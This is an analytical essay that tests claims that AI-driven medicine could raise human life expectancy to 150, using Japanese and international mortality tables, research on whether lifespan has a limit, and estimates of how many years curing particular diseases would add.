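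The ministry's tables imply that between 1947 and 1955, death rates in Japan fell by about 13% a year among girls under 15 and 14% a year among women aged 15 to 39. Both declines were faster than the 10% a year of escape velocity. Death rates fell by about 6% a year at ages 40 to 64 and about 3.5% a year at ages 65 to 89.

### The doubling of the twentieth century

Amodei's extrapolation to 150 starts from a life expectancy of about 40 at the beginning of the twentieth century, which is low for the richest countries. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* reports that life expectancy in the most advantaged of them had already reached about 50 by 1900. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives US figures of 49.2 in 1900 and 77.9 in 2007, a rise of just under 60%.

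Japan comes much closer to a doubling. Women's life expectancy there went from 44.9 years around 1900 to 84.6 in 2000. Arriaga's method, applied to each period in turn, splits that rise as follows. (The ministry does not list the share of women reaching 15 for every year, so the split between the two youngest groups rests on an estimate from remaining life expectancy at neighbouring ages.)

| Japanese women | Rise in life expectancy, in years | From ages under 15 | From 15–39 | From 40–64 | From 65 and over |
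|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1903 to 1947 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1947 to 1955 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1955 to 1980 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1980 to 2000 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Whole century | 39.8 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 2000 to 2024 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Lower mortality in childhood accounts for 42% of the century's rise in life expectancy, and lower mortality in old age for 21%. The childhood gains can't be repeated because few Japanese women now die young. In the 2024 table, 98.9% reach 40 and 94.4% reach 65. If none died before 65, life expectancy would be 89.4 years, only 2.3 years higher than it is. A second doubling would have to come almost entirely from lower mortality after 65, which contributed 8.5 years to the first doubling.

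Amodei's argument is stronger if it starts from old age. Lower death rates among the old also nearly doubled Japanese women's remaining life expectancy at 65, from 11.4 years around 1900 to 22.4 in 2000, with almost all of the gain coming after 1947. Men's rose less, from 10.1 to 17.5 years. But if women's remaining life expectancy at 65 doubled again from its 2024 level of 24.4 years, their life expectancy at birth would rise to about 110.

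The long record points to a similar number. It has risen in a straight line, by a fairly constant number of years per decade, whereas repeated doubling would need ever larger gains. At two and a half years per decade, life expectancy for women in Hong Kong would rise from 88 to about 113 in another century and take nearly 250 years to reach 150. Vaupel extended the line to 122.5 years in 2150, according to Discover's *Staying Alive*. Amodei's own figures give 110 if the 35 years gained from 40 to 75 are added again. If AI did fit a century of such progress into a decade, the trend would support a life expectancy of about 110, which would be remarkable but still 40 years short of Amodei's claim of 150.

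Kurzweil's four months of added life per calendar year is also a little above the long-term trend of three months. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) reports that trend, and Kurzweil's online library posted its abstract. Some countries have gained much more than four months per year while catching up with the leaders. Song and Lim calculate that South Korean men gained 0.70 years, or more than eight months, per year from 1990 to 2007. For people now alive, the gain in life expectancy at their own age matters more than the gain at birth. Life expectancy at 65 for Japanese women rose by two and a half months per calendar year between 1970 and 2010, but by only one month per year between 2000 and 2024.

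### How fast death rates fall after 65

Nearly all further gains must come from older people, so the 10% needed for escape velocity is best compared with the observed fall in death rates after 65. The figures below come from the shares of Japanese women in the ministry's tables who survive from 65 to 75 and from 75 to 90.

| Japanese women | Average yearly fall in death rates, ages 65–74 | Ages 75–89 |
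|---|---|---|
| 1947–1955 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 1955–1970 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 1970–1980 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 2000–2010 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 2010–2020 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Needed for a year per year | 10% | 10% |

The fastest decade of decline for either age group was the 1970s, when mortality between ages 65 and 74 fell 4.2% a year. The fastest five-year decline was about 4.6% a year, for women aged 75 to 89 in the late 1990s. These declines are very fast by the standards of other countries. Vaupel and colleagues report that the risk of death for an 85-year-old Swedish woman fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, or 1.3% a year. In the United States, the risk at the same age fell from 14% to 7%, or about 1% a year. At 95 the decline was slower still, from 31% to 22%.

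In 2016, a 70-year-old Japanese woman had the same risk of death as a 55-year-old in 1966. The matching ages in 1966 were 59 in France and 63 in Sweden and the United States. Averaged over the four countries, both sexes and ages from 50 to 90, the age at which people faced a given risk of death rose by about ten years over that half century, or 0.2 years per year. At escape velocity it would have risen by fifty years, and a 70-year-old woman in 2016 would have had the risk of a 20-year-old in 1966.

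Swiss records go back further. Rousson and Paccaud (2010), in *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy*, looked only at people who had reached 50. Among these women, nine in ten died by age 81 in 1876 and by age 96 in 2006, a rise of 15 years in 130. Rousson and Paccaud attribute slightly less than half of the gain in average lifespan after 50 to deaths occurring closer together in age, and the rest to a longer span overall.

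If death rates in the hypothetical population fell by 4% a year indefinitely at every age, newborns would live to about 133 on average, and a 60-year-old could expect another 37 years instead of 27. Japan achieved a decline this fast in one age group during its best decade, but no country has come close to sustaining it for a century.

### Is progress slowing?

Olshansky has argued since 1990 that the rise must slow. That year he predicted that life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85 even if medicine advanced faster, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The forecast has held up less well for women than for the two sexes together. Japanese women's life expectancy passed 85 by 2005, but the average of the two sexes in Japan was 84.3 in 2025. No country in the ministry's international list for 2024 reaches 85 on that measure, though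 Hong Kong does, at 85.6.

In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues re-examined the question using data for 1990 to 2019 from the eight longest-lived countries (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere. The average pace was about two and a half years per decade in 1990 and had fallen by the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that the longest-lived populations have still gained six and a half years since 1990, which is 2.2 years per decade.

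Studies suggest that gains in life expectancy have slowed in South Korea and Hong Kong, which Scientific American describes as exceptions where gains had sped up. Song and Lim find that the annual gain for South Korean men fell from 0.70 years to 0.47 after 2007, and for women from 0.48 to 0.34. Zheng and colleagues calculate that women in Hong Kong gained 2.1 years between 1986 and 1995 but only 1.2 between 2006 and 2015. Japan had earlier followed the same pattern of fast gains and then slower ones. All the South Korean rates were above the 0.3 years per year that Olshansky calls radical, so by his definition a whole country achieved radical life extension for thirty years, mostly by catching up with longer-lived countries.

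His study also estimates that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will live to 100. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes the study's conclusion that these shares are unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men anywhere, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

Vaupel and colleagues, by contrast, project that half of the Japanese children born in 2015 will reach 108, and half of the American ones 100. They assume that life expectancy will keep rising by two years per decade throughout these children's lives, the average pace in France, Japan, Sweden and the United States since the middle of the twentieth century. Olshansky's percentages allow for very little progress, since 8% of people already reach 100 in the invented population, where life expectancy is 85 and death rates never change. The two sides agree fairly well about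 the past but disagree about whether a further century of progress is a natural assumption or an extravagant one.

The case for Vaupel's assumption rests heavily on the failure of earlier pessimistic forecasts. Oeppen and Vaupel point out that experts repeatedly declared life expectancy to be near its ceiling, and that it then rose past each supposed limit. Late in the twentieth century, the United Nations still built a fixed limit into its projections. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton guessed that centuries of draconian eugenics might stretch the human lifespan from 70 years to 75. Oeppen and Vaupel attributed the flattening in single countries to leaders falling behind while laggards catch up, which bends the national curves even as the record life expectancy keeps rising.

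That answer was stronger in 2002 than it is now, because record life expectancy no longer rises in a straight line. Even in 2002, not everyone accepted that it did. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from the French demographic institute INED, argues that the pace had varied with the kind of disease that medicine was defeating, and was faster during the fight against infections than during the later decline in heart disease and stroke. The Japanese table above fits this view. The failure of past ceilings is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it can't be used to predict how fast the record will rise.

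### Generations born since 1939

Most of these figures are for period life expectancy. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers cohort life expectancy in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national figure rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. This is faster than the rise in record period life expectancy because each generation also benefits from progress made during its own lifetime. Had that pace continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average.

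Six different methods of forecasting death rates at ages not yet reached by people born from 1939 to 2000 all gave a slower rise in life expectancy, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. None of the forecasts had any generation living to 100 on average.

Because forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, five of the methods were tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. One widely used method, Lee–Carter, underestimated life expectancy by 2.4 years on average. That error is about 79% as large as the shortfall it predicts for the next twenty birth years, so its forecast alone would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The method that forecast the fastest future rise, 0.29 years of life expectancy per birth year, also did best in the test, with an average error of only 0.4 years. A real slowdown of about a third is therefore more believable than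 one of a half.

Most of the slowdown in life expectancy gains has already happened. Andrade and colleagues used Arriaga's method on Switzerland and found that 54% of the slowdown came from ages under five, 70% from ages under 20, and only 5% from ages over 60. Everyone in the study had already lived through the ages under 20, so the figures for those ages come from recorded deaths. Too few Swiss children died in the later twentieth century for further progress at those ages to add much to life expectancy.

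They also asked what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast at every age. In Switzerland, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year instead of 0.20, still well short of 0.46. People over 60 would contribute 0.21 years of that rise, more than double their forecast contribution and nearly twice what they contributed for the generations born before 1939.

This test is mild compared with the claims about AI. Death rates among Japanese women aged 75 to 89 have lately fallen by about 2% a year, and doubling that gives 4%, roughly what Japan achieved in the 1990s. Escape velocity would require five times the recent pace. Andrade and colleagues say that medical breakthroughs could upset any forecast, and that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit. A slowdown that comes mostly from the near-disappearance of child deaths is weak evidence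 about what a treatment for ageing could do for a 70-year-old.

### Regions that kept going

National averages can hide places where progress continues. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, 2026) divided 13 western European countries, home to about 400 million people, into 450 regions and followed them from 1992 to 2019. In the 1990s, average life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19, the yearly gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women.

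Gains slowed most in the regions with the lowest life expectancy. In the lowest tenth, men's gains fell from 129 days a year in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s, and women's from 94 to 39. In the top tenth, men's gains fell from 90 days a year to 77, and women's from 60 to 44. Bonnet and colleagues describe the leading regions' progress as remarkably stable and take it as a sign that life expectancy has not yet hit a limit. That description is generous for women in the top tenth, whose annual gains shrank by about a quarter. It better fits the single best region in each year, where men's gains rose from 64 days a year to 96 and women's fell from 56 to 48.

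The leading group also changes over time. Bonnet and colleagues find that the regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd to first in male life expectancy between 2005 and 2019, while well-paid work was concentrating in big cities. Some of that rise may reflect who moved there. The study shows that gains of two or three months a year were still possible for men in the leading regions in 2019, a few years after progress had stalled in many countries. None of the leading regions came near a gain of 365 days a year.

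### Slower gains and slower falls

Shrinking life disparity can slow the rise in life expectancy even when death rates fall as fast as ever, as it did in twentieth-century Sweden. Japan has had one slowdown of this kind and another in which death rates themselves fell more slowly. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by 0.44 years per year from 1955 to 1980 but by only 0.29 from 1980 to 2000, even though the yearly fall in their death rates at ages 75 to 89 nearly tripled, from 1.2% to 3.4%. The second period was the best two decades that old Japanese women have had, but life expectancy rose more slowly because there were few young lives left to save.

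After 2000 the gain in life expectancy dropped again, to 0.16 years per year up to 2020, this time because death rates fell more slowly. The yearly decline went from a little over 3% to about 2% in both of the older age groups, which is enough to explain most of the drop.

In western Europe, progress against mortality has slowed mainly in late middle age. Bonnet and colleagues find that women's risk of dying between 55 and 74 fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. For men, the yearly fall slowed from 2.0% to 1.2%. At ages 35 to 54 and 75 to 84, the risk fell at least as fast in the 2010s as in the 1990s for nearly every group. In parts of Germany, the risk between 55 and 74 rose. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that smoking, which western German women took up later than women elsewhere, is one likely reason.

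Life disparity also kept falling between 2010 and 2019 in most of the countries covered by *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries*. When disparity is lower, the same percentage fall in death rates adds less to life expectancy, which explains part of the recent slowdown. But death rates have also fallen more slowly. *Benchmarking progress in non-communicable diseases* reports that deaths from chronic diseases declined more slowly in 2010–19 than in the previous decade in nearly all high-income countries, and that in some places they rose. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK, Germany* dates the change to about 2012 in many of these countries, well before COVID-19.

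The chronic-disease study found that how much a country improved after 2010 was unrelated to how low its death rate already was. If death rates were approaching a floor, the countries with the lowest rates should have slowed most.

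## What deaths at the oldest ages say about a limit on lifespan

If the human body sets a limit on lifespan, that limit should show most clearly among the very old. But few people reach 105, and researchers studying the same few thousand deaths have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they define a limit differently.

### Three kinds of limit

A limit can be an age that nobody could ever pass, however many people lived. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) explains that the death rate would then have to climb to infinity as people approached that age, which statisticians sometimes call a "wall of death". A death rate that keeps rising isn't enough, because under the Gompertz rule it rises for ever and people of every age still have some chance of surviving another year.

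A limit can also be an age that people are so unlikely to reach that nobody does in practice. In the invented population, about one newborn in eight billion trillion would reach 130. This kind of limit rises when more people reach old age, even if death rates in old age stay the same.

Finally, everyone who has reached 110 so far did so without a treatment that changes ageing, so any limit calculated from their deaths may hold only until someone invents one.

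### The record since 1997

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days, and nobody has verifiably lived longer. In *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016), Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg concluded that the maximum is "fixed and subject to natural constraints". Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum human lifespan has already been reached, Einstein researchers conclude* (2016) summarises their two arguments. First, survival since 1900 had improved much less after age 100 than before it. Second, in the United States, France, Japan and the UK, the age of the oldest person to die each year rose from the 1970s to the early 1990s, then levelled off around 1995. Dong, Milholland and Vijg put the natural maximum at about 115 and treated Calment as an outlier. They estimated the chance of anyone in the world living to 125 in a given year at less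 than 1 in 10,000.

Most of the criticism was about the levelling off. Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, point out that Dong's team chose 1995 as the breakpoint by looking at the graph, then tested for a break in the same data. The test used only the oldest death in each year, which left 21 data points before the break and 12 after it. The result also depended heavily on Calment. If she had died at 114, the two periods would no longer have differed significantly. If she had reached the same age but died in 2004, the decline after 1995 would have become a rise.

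Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, traced the apparent break to records that covered different years in different countries, such as 1980 to 2003 for the United States and 1996 to 2005 for Japan. As a result, the combined number of recorded deaths after age 110 varied between 0 and 42 a year, and it fell after 1995. The oldest of 40 people is usually older than the oldest of five, so the yearly maximum age at death fell too. When they plotted each country separately, they saw no break. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, also found rounding errors and a mistake with logarithms in the original analysis.

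Dong and his colleagues defended their result in *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, where they analysed a list of record ages supplied by Aubrey de Grey and again found a break in the mid-1990s. But even a real break would reveal little about a limit, because the yearly record depends heavily on how many people reach a great age. The opposite claim has the same weakness. McGill University's *No detectable limit to how long people can live* (2017) reports that the biologists Bryan Hughes and Siegfried Hekimi extended the trend lines and found that maximum lifespan could keep rising far into the future. According to Time's *How long can humans live*, the critics as a group argued only that it was too early to accept a maximum, and did not claim that lifespan has none.

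*Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* disputes Calment's own age too, but most of the statistical results in this field barely change when she is excluded.

### Death rates after 105

The death rate among the very old is a better guide than the record lifespan, because it draws on everyone who reaches those ages. Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, studied all 3,836 people in Italy who were 105 or older at some time between 2009 and 2015. Italy's statistics office contacted the towns where they lived and required a death certificate for each person who had died and a certificate of survival for everyone else. It also collected birth certificates for those over 110.

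After age 105, the death rate stopped rising. It stayed at about 0.645 a year, so 47.5% of people died within a year, and survivors of any age past 105 could expect to live about another 1.55 years. The best estimate was that the death rate rose 1.3% with each year of age, too little to distinguish from zero. Between ages 65 and 80, the death rate for Italian women born in 1904 had risen about 10% with each year of age.

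In one sense, these Italians had reached escape velocity, because their remaining life expectancy no longer shrank as they aged. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years also comes from dividing 1 by a constant death rate, but his rate is about 900 times lower.

A group's death rate can stay flat even while each person's own risk keeps climbing, because the frailest die first and the survivors are increasingly people who were robust to begin with. A flat rate therefore doesn't show that individuals stop ageing. Barbi and colleagues think this selection must be an important part of the explanation for the flat rate. Rootzén and Zholud are less sure. They argue that the mix of frail and robust people who reach 110 should vary between countries and periods, but they found no difference in death rates after that age.

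The plateau makes almost no difference to average lifespan, because so few people live long enough to benefit from it. McCarthy and Wang (2023) calculated in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* that raising the plateau from a death rate of two-thirds a year to 1 a year would shorten average remaining life at 50 by about five days. Removing it would take off another four hours. But the plateau greatly affects the chance of matching the record lifespan. In the invented population, where death rates never level off, a 110-year-old has about a 1 in 20 million chance of reaching Calment's age. If the death rate stopped rising at 110, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000.

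### Could errors create the plateau?

Saul Newman argues that the plateau comes from mistakes in recorded ages. In *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus* (Newman, 2018), he shows that error rates below 1 in 10,000 are enough to produce one.

Such small error rates can matter because the number of survivors drops so fast with age. Of ten million people born into the invented population, about 64,000 would reach 107 and only 11 would reach 117. If one in 10,000 of the 107-year-olds had papers with a birth date ten years too early, about six false 117-year-olds would join the 11 real ones. The false ones would die at the lower rate of 107-year-olds, so the recorded death rate at 117 would be nearly a quarter too low.

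Newman's *Plane inclinations* (2018) applies the argument to the Italian data and adds that the plateau depends on the age range Barbi and colleagues chose. Wachter, who co-wrote the Italian study, replies in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) that Newman tested an imagined pattern of errors and did not examine the Italian records. Errors at extreme ages would have to be implausibly common to produce the plateau. The way Italy registered births also rules out the clerical mistakes in birth year that Newman assumes, at least for people over 110, whose certificates the statistics office collected. Wachter's reply is convincing for Italy, but much less so for countries with poorer records.

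Another objection is that the Italian data, even if accurate, may not apply elsewhere. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* notes that death rates after 105 have fallen over time in Italy, while those of centenarians in many other countries have barely changed. When death rates fall from year to year, people reach 108 in a year with lower death rates than the year they turned 105, which can make the rise in mortality with age look flatter than it is. The article also cites the demographer Dennis Feehan, who found that the Gompertz rule fitted old-age deaths poorly in France and Italy but reasonably well in Sweden and the Netherlands.

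Some of the disagreement may arise because the plateau starts at different ages in different generations. *Rescheduled, not redefined* finds that death rates level off at later ages in each successive generation, among people born between the mid-nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in twelve populations. Two studies of the same age range could therefore disagree because the people in one had reached their plateau and the people in the other had not.

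### How far off could a wall be?

Extreme-value statistics, which deals with rare events such as the worst floods, can test directly for a hard limit. Researchers fit a curve to lifetimes beyond some high age and estimate its shape parameter. A negative value means there is a hard limit, a finite age at which the death rate climbs to infinity, while zero means the rate stays constant and a positive value means it falls. Rootzén and Zholud applied this method to 566 people from several countries with carefully checked ages above 110. They estimated the parameter at −0.03, with a margin of error that included zero. Assuming a constant death rate, they estimated a 47% chance of surviving each further year and found no detectable difference between women and men or between Japan and the West.

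A database of people who died between two dates leaves out anyone who outlived the second date. Rootzén and Zholud found an apparent limit of 116 years in Japan when they ignored this omission, but it disappeared when they corrected for it.

The starting age of the analysis matters just as much. Belzile and colleagues combined data from several countries and repeated the analysis from three starting ages.

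| Lifetimes included | Best estimate of the limit, in years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Over 105 | 135 | 131 to 143 |
| Over 108 | 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| Over 110 | More than 180, if there is a limit | 131 to no upper bound |

Belzile and colleagues trust only deaths after about age 109. Death rates are still rising before then, and a curve fitted to younger people extends that rise until it implies a finite limit on lifespan, which helps explain why some studies find low limits. *Human mortality at extreme age* describes one study that reported a finite limit from about 285,000 Dutch deaths after age 92, of which 97% occurred by age 101. Another found a limit of 123 years from Japanese people aged 100 or more.

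But the number of people in the data roughly halves with each year added to the starting age, so tests could miss a limit at a very high age. Belzile and colleagues report that with pooled data, the standard tests would detect a limit below 130 more than 80% of the time, but a limit below 140 only a little over 50% of the time. The data are therefore fairly good evidence against a limit in the 120s, but provide very little evidence about whether there is one at 150.

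### Forty coin tosses

Even without a fixed limit on lifespan, hardly anyone would live far past the present record. If the chance of dying each year stayed at one half after 110, a 110-year-old would have about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of reaching 150, the same as tossing 40 heads in a row. If death rates kept rising as in the invented population, the chance would be about one in 10^159. Only about 2 women in 100,000, and a tenth as many men, even reach 110.

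Pearce and Raftery (2021) turned such odds into a forecast in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*. They estimated the death rate after 110 from 1,119 deaths in 13 countries and combined it with projections of how many people in those countries will reach 110 by 2080, allowing for uncertainty in both.

| Age | Chance that a 110-year-old reaches it, at even odds each year | Chance that anyone in the 13 countries reaches it this century |
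|---|---|---|
| 124 | 1 in 16,000 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 1 in 66,000 | 89% |
| 128 | 1 in 260,000 | 44% |
| 130 | 1 in a million | 13% |
| 134 | 1 in 17 million | 0.8% |
| 140 | 1 in a billion | 0.01% |

If the odds keep roughly halving with each extra year, the chance that anyone in this group reaches 150 is about one in ten million.

These figures differ greatly from those of Dong and colleagues, whose yearly odds imply a chance of less than 1% that anyone reaches 125 by 2100. The difference comes from the growing number of people who will reach 110 and from the assumption that death rates stay flat after that age. Pearce and Raftery say researchers will need to recheck that assumption as more people reach such ages. Neither forecast allows for a treatment that changes ageing.

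For a 110-year-old to have an even chance of reaching 150, the yearly risk of death would have to fall from 50% to about 1.7%, roughly the risk for a 73-year-old in the invented population. If the risk fell to 10%, about one in 70 would reach 150.

### Do the curves meet at 95?

In *Compensation Effect of Mortality as a Challenge to Life Extension*, Natalia Gavrilova and Leonid Gavrilov calculated the age at which the mortality curves of different populations meet. The curves converge because death rates rise faster with age in populations where they are low in early adulthood. Gavrilova and Gavrilov fitted the Gompertz rule, with Makeham's constant added, to deaths between ages 30 and 80 in 6,266 life tables from around the world. For the richer countries, the curves met at 94.7 years, almost exactly the age they had calculated more than 30 years earlier from much older data.

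If the meeting point were fixed, so that progress only tilted the invented population's curve around its present death rate at 95, life expectancy could never rise above about 96. Gavrilova and Gavrilov suggest that the processes that damage the body run at about the same speed in everyone, whatever their circumstances. They also cite their finding that centenarians' siblings have little or no survival advantage after 100.

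However, the yearly risk of death at 95 has fallen from 31% to 22% since 1950 in Vaupel's American figures. The fitted curves meet at a death rate of about 0.47 a year, which is higher than either figure. The meeting point therefore comes from projecting the curves upwards from younger ages, and need not describe real 95-year-olds. The slope for Japanese women is also gentler than the pattern predicts. The convergence is good evidence that past progress has helped people in middle age more than the very old, but it does not establish that the pattern must continue.

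### Why the record may rise again

McCarthy and Wang followed groups of people born in the same year, in 19 countries, and distinguished two kinds of progress. They tracked the age at which the death rate reaches two-thirds a year, which is about 110 in the invented population. If fewer people die young but that age stays the same, deaths are becoming concentrated in the years just below it, which is mortality compression. If that age rises, deaths are moving to later ages, which they call postponement.

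For most of the period McCarthy and Wang studied, compression dominated. Among Swedish men, the marker barely moved over two centuries of births up to 1900. A first episode of postponement raised it by around five years for people born in the later nineteenth century, mainly among women. A much larger episode began with people born around 1910. McCarthy and Wang estimate that the marker may rise by up to ten years between people born in 1910 and those born in 1950. They project that Swedish women born in 1950 will live 7.5 years longer after age 50 than those born in 1900, with 60% of the gain coming from postponement. For men, they project a gain of 9.5 years, with 70% coming from postponement.

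This could explain why the record has stalled. Anyone old enough to have passed 122 by 2021 was born before 1899, too early to benefit from the large wave of postponement. McCarthy and Wang expect records to rise by about 2060, as the people who did benefit reach extreme old age. They give a 95% chance that the last Swedish woman born in 1950 will die between the ages of 117 and 125.5. Many people in these later generations are still alive, so the estimates depend partly on the Gompertz rule continuing to hold for them. A higher plateau would lower the expected records by up to four years.

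The marker has moved by at most ten years in any episode, and that move took place across people born over a forty-year period. Shifting today's death rates far enough to raise the average lifespan to 150 would move it by 65 years.

### Biological estimates near 150

Some researchers have tried to calculate a limit from the body's ability to recover. Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*, used repeated blood counts from customers of a diagnostics laboratory. They combined each person's counts into a single score related to the risk of death, then measured how long the score took to settle after a disturbance. Recovery slowed with age, and they extended this trend to estimate the age at which the body would no longer recover. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* gives this age as 120 to 150 years, under ideal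 biological conditions.

*Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data reveals independent markers of longevity* reports a similar pattern in step counts from Fitbit users. Recovery typically took a few weeks, and its speed fell roughly linearly with age, reaching zero sometime after 100. Steele writes that many estimates of a limit are around 150, citing, among others, a 2026 paper in *npj Aging*.

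The estimates based on recovery extend a trend seen at ordinary ages by decades, to ages that almost nobody has reached. A modest change in the trend at those ages would shift the estimated limit by many years, which is one reason the range is as wide as 120 to 150. The estimates also depend on nothing restoring the body's ability to recover, which a treatment for ageing would try to do.

These figures are limits on how long anyone could live, whereas Amodei's 150 is an average lifespan. An average of 150 is incompatible with these limits unless treatment raises them. In the invented population, the oldest of ten million people outlives the average by about 34 years. With the same spread in ages at death, a maximum of 150 would mean an average of about 116.

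### What a new treatment would change

The data show that preventing deaths before 110 would not make lives of 150 years common unless death rates after 110 also fell enormously. Suppose that all of the roughly 130 million babies born each year reached 110 and then had a 50% chance of dying each year. Life expectancy would be about 111, and someone would turn 150 roughly once every 8,000 years.

Existing medicine has done little to lower death rates at the oldest ages. Rootzén and Zholud found that people who reached 110 lived another 1.30 years on average if they died by 1996 and 1.20 years if they died between 1997 and 2008, a difference that could easily be chance. But Barbi and colleagues found that Italian death rates after 105 fell by about 2% with each successive year of birth. At that pace, it would take more than 90 birth years for the yearly risk of death to fall from 50% to 10%.

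This evidence can't show how far a new kind of treatment could extend life, because everyone in the data aged without one. Researchers on both sides accept this. Belzile and colleagues limit their conclusions to a world without "major medical advances". Vijg allows that breakthroughs might take people past the limit he calculated, but says they would have to overwhelm the many genetic variants that seem to determine human lifespan. Deaths among untreated people can't settle that biological argument.

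Deaths after 110 could help show whether a treatment had worked. Rootzén and Zholud calculate that a rise of 5% or more in yearly survival would show up in a new set of data as large as theirs. They also expect the highest age at death between 2018 and 2042 to be between 119 and 128, and would take a maximum outside that range as a sign that survival had changed. Direct proof of a 150-year life will take longer, since a person who is 110 today cannot turn 150 before 2066.

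## How many years curing diseases would add

A complete cure for cancer would add about three years to life expectancy in Japan, and a complete cure for heart disease a little over one. Most people find these figures low, since cancer kills about a quarter of Japanese men and a fifth of Japanese women. The figures come from a cause-deleted life table, which shows how long people would live if one cause of death disappeared and all the others stayed the same. The same method can directly estimate how many years people would gain if disease ended, as Hassabis predicts, or if the cures in Amodei's essay arrived.

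### Removing one cause of death

Demographers take the death rate at each age from a life table and split it by cause, using the causes recorded on death certificates. They then subtract the part due to one disease and recalculate how many people survive to each age. The gain from curing that disease is the resulting increase in life expectancy.

Suppose one disease causes a quarter of deaths at every age in the invented population. Without it, the death rate at 80 falls from 3.4% to 2.5%, and life expectancy rises from 85 to 87.9. A quarter of newborns would have died of the disease, so the average gain of 2.9 years per newborn equals 11.5 years for each person saved. These people don't gain more because most are already old when the disease would have killed them, and their risk of dying from other causes doubles every seven years. Olshansky compares this to Whac-a-Mole, where each mole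 is a disease and "the longer people live, the more moles come up" (Scientific American).

Japan's health ministry (MHLW) publishes such calculations every year. The last column below shows the years that removing each cause of death would add, divided by the chance of dying from that cause.

| Japan, 2025 (men / women) | Chance of dying from it | Years added to life expectancy at birth | Extra years per person saved |
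|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25% / 19% | 3.07 / 2.66 | 12 / 14 |
| Heart disease | 14% / 14% | 1.36 / 1.08 | 10 / 7 |
| Stroke | 6% / 6% | 0.64 / 0.55 | 11 / 9 |
| Pneumonia | 6% / 5% | 0.45 / 0.30 | 7 / 7 |
| Senility | 9% / 22% | 0.47 / 1.25 | 5 / 6 |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke together | 45% / 40% | 5.84 / 4.77 | 13 / 12 |

More Japanese women die of senility, meaning old age with no more specific cause, than of cancer, but eliminating senility would add less than half as much to their life expectancy as eliminating cancer, because it kills them much later. Suicide tends to kill men much younger, so although it accounted for only 1.7% of men's deaths in the MHLW life table for 2024, preventing it would add 0.56 years to their life expectancy, or about 33 years for each man saved.

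The gains also shrink with age. Curing cancer would add 3.07 years for a newborn boy, 1.81 for a man of 75 and about half a year for a man of 90.

The ministry's list does not include dementia. In the invented population, a disease that caused a fifth of all deaths after age 80 and none before would lower life expectancy by about one year. Preventing Alzheimer's could therefore greatly improve the last decade of many people's lives while lengthening those lives very little.

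### Where a cure would add more

Gains from curing cancer are similar elsewhere in East Asia. In South Korea, a cure would have added 3.3 years to life expectancy in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Life Expectancy for Newborns Last Year Reaches 83.7 Years* (2025). In Taiwan, 黃 (2026) reports in *內政部：國人平均歲命81歲 排斥惡性腫瘤再增3.7歲* that curing cancer would have added 3.70 years in 2025, curing heart disease 1.54 and curing pneumonia 1.13. The gain from curing cancer there was 4.10 years in 2015. A cure adds fewer years as cancer kills fewer people or kills them later.

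A cure would add far more years where the disease still kills many people in middle age. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* puts the gain from removing heart disease and stroke at 8.13 years, compared with 2.68 for cancer. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* estimates that removing HIV and tuberculosis from part of rural South Africa in 2004–2007, at the height of its HIV epidemic, would have added 10 years to men's remaining life expectancy at age 15 and 14.7 years to women's. By 2017–18, after deaths from both diseases had fallen, the gain would have been about three years.

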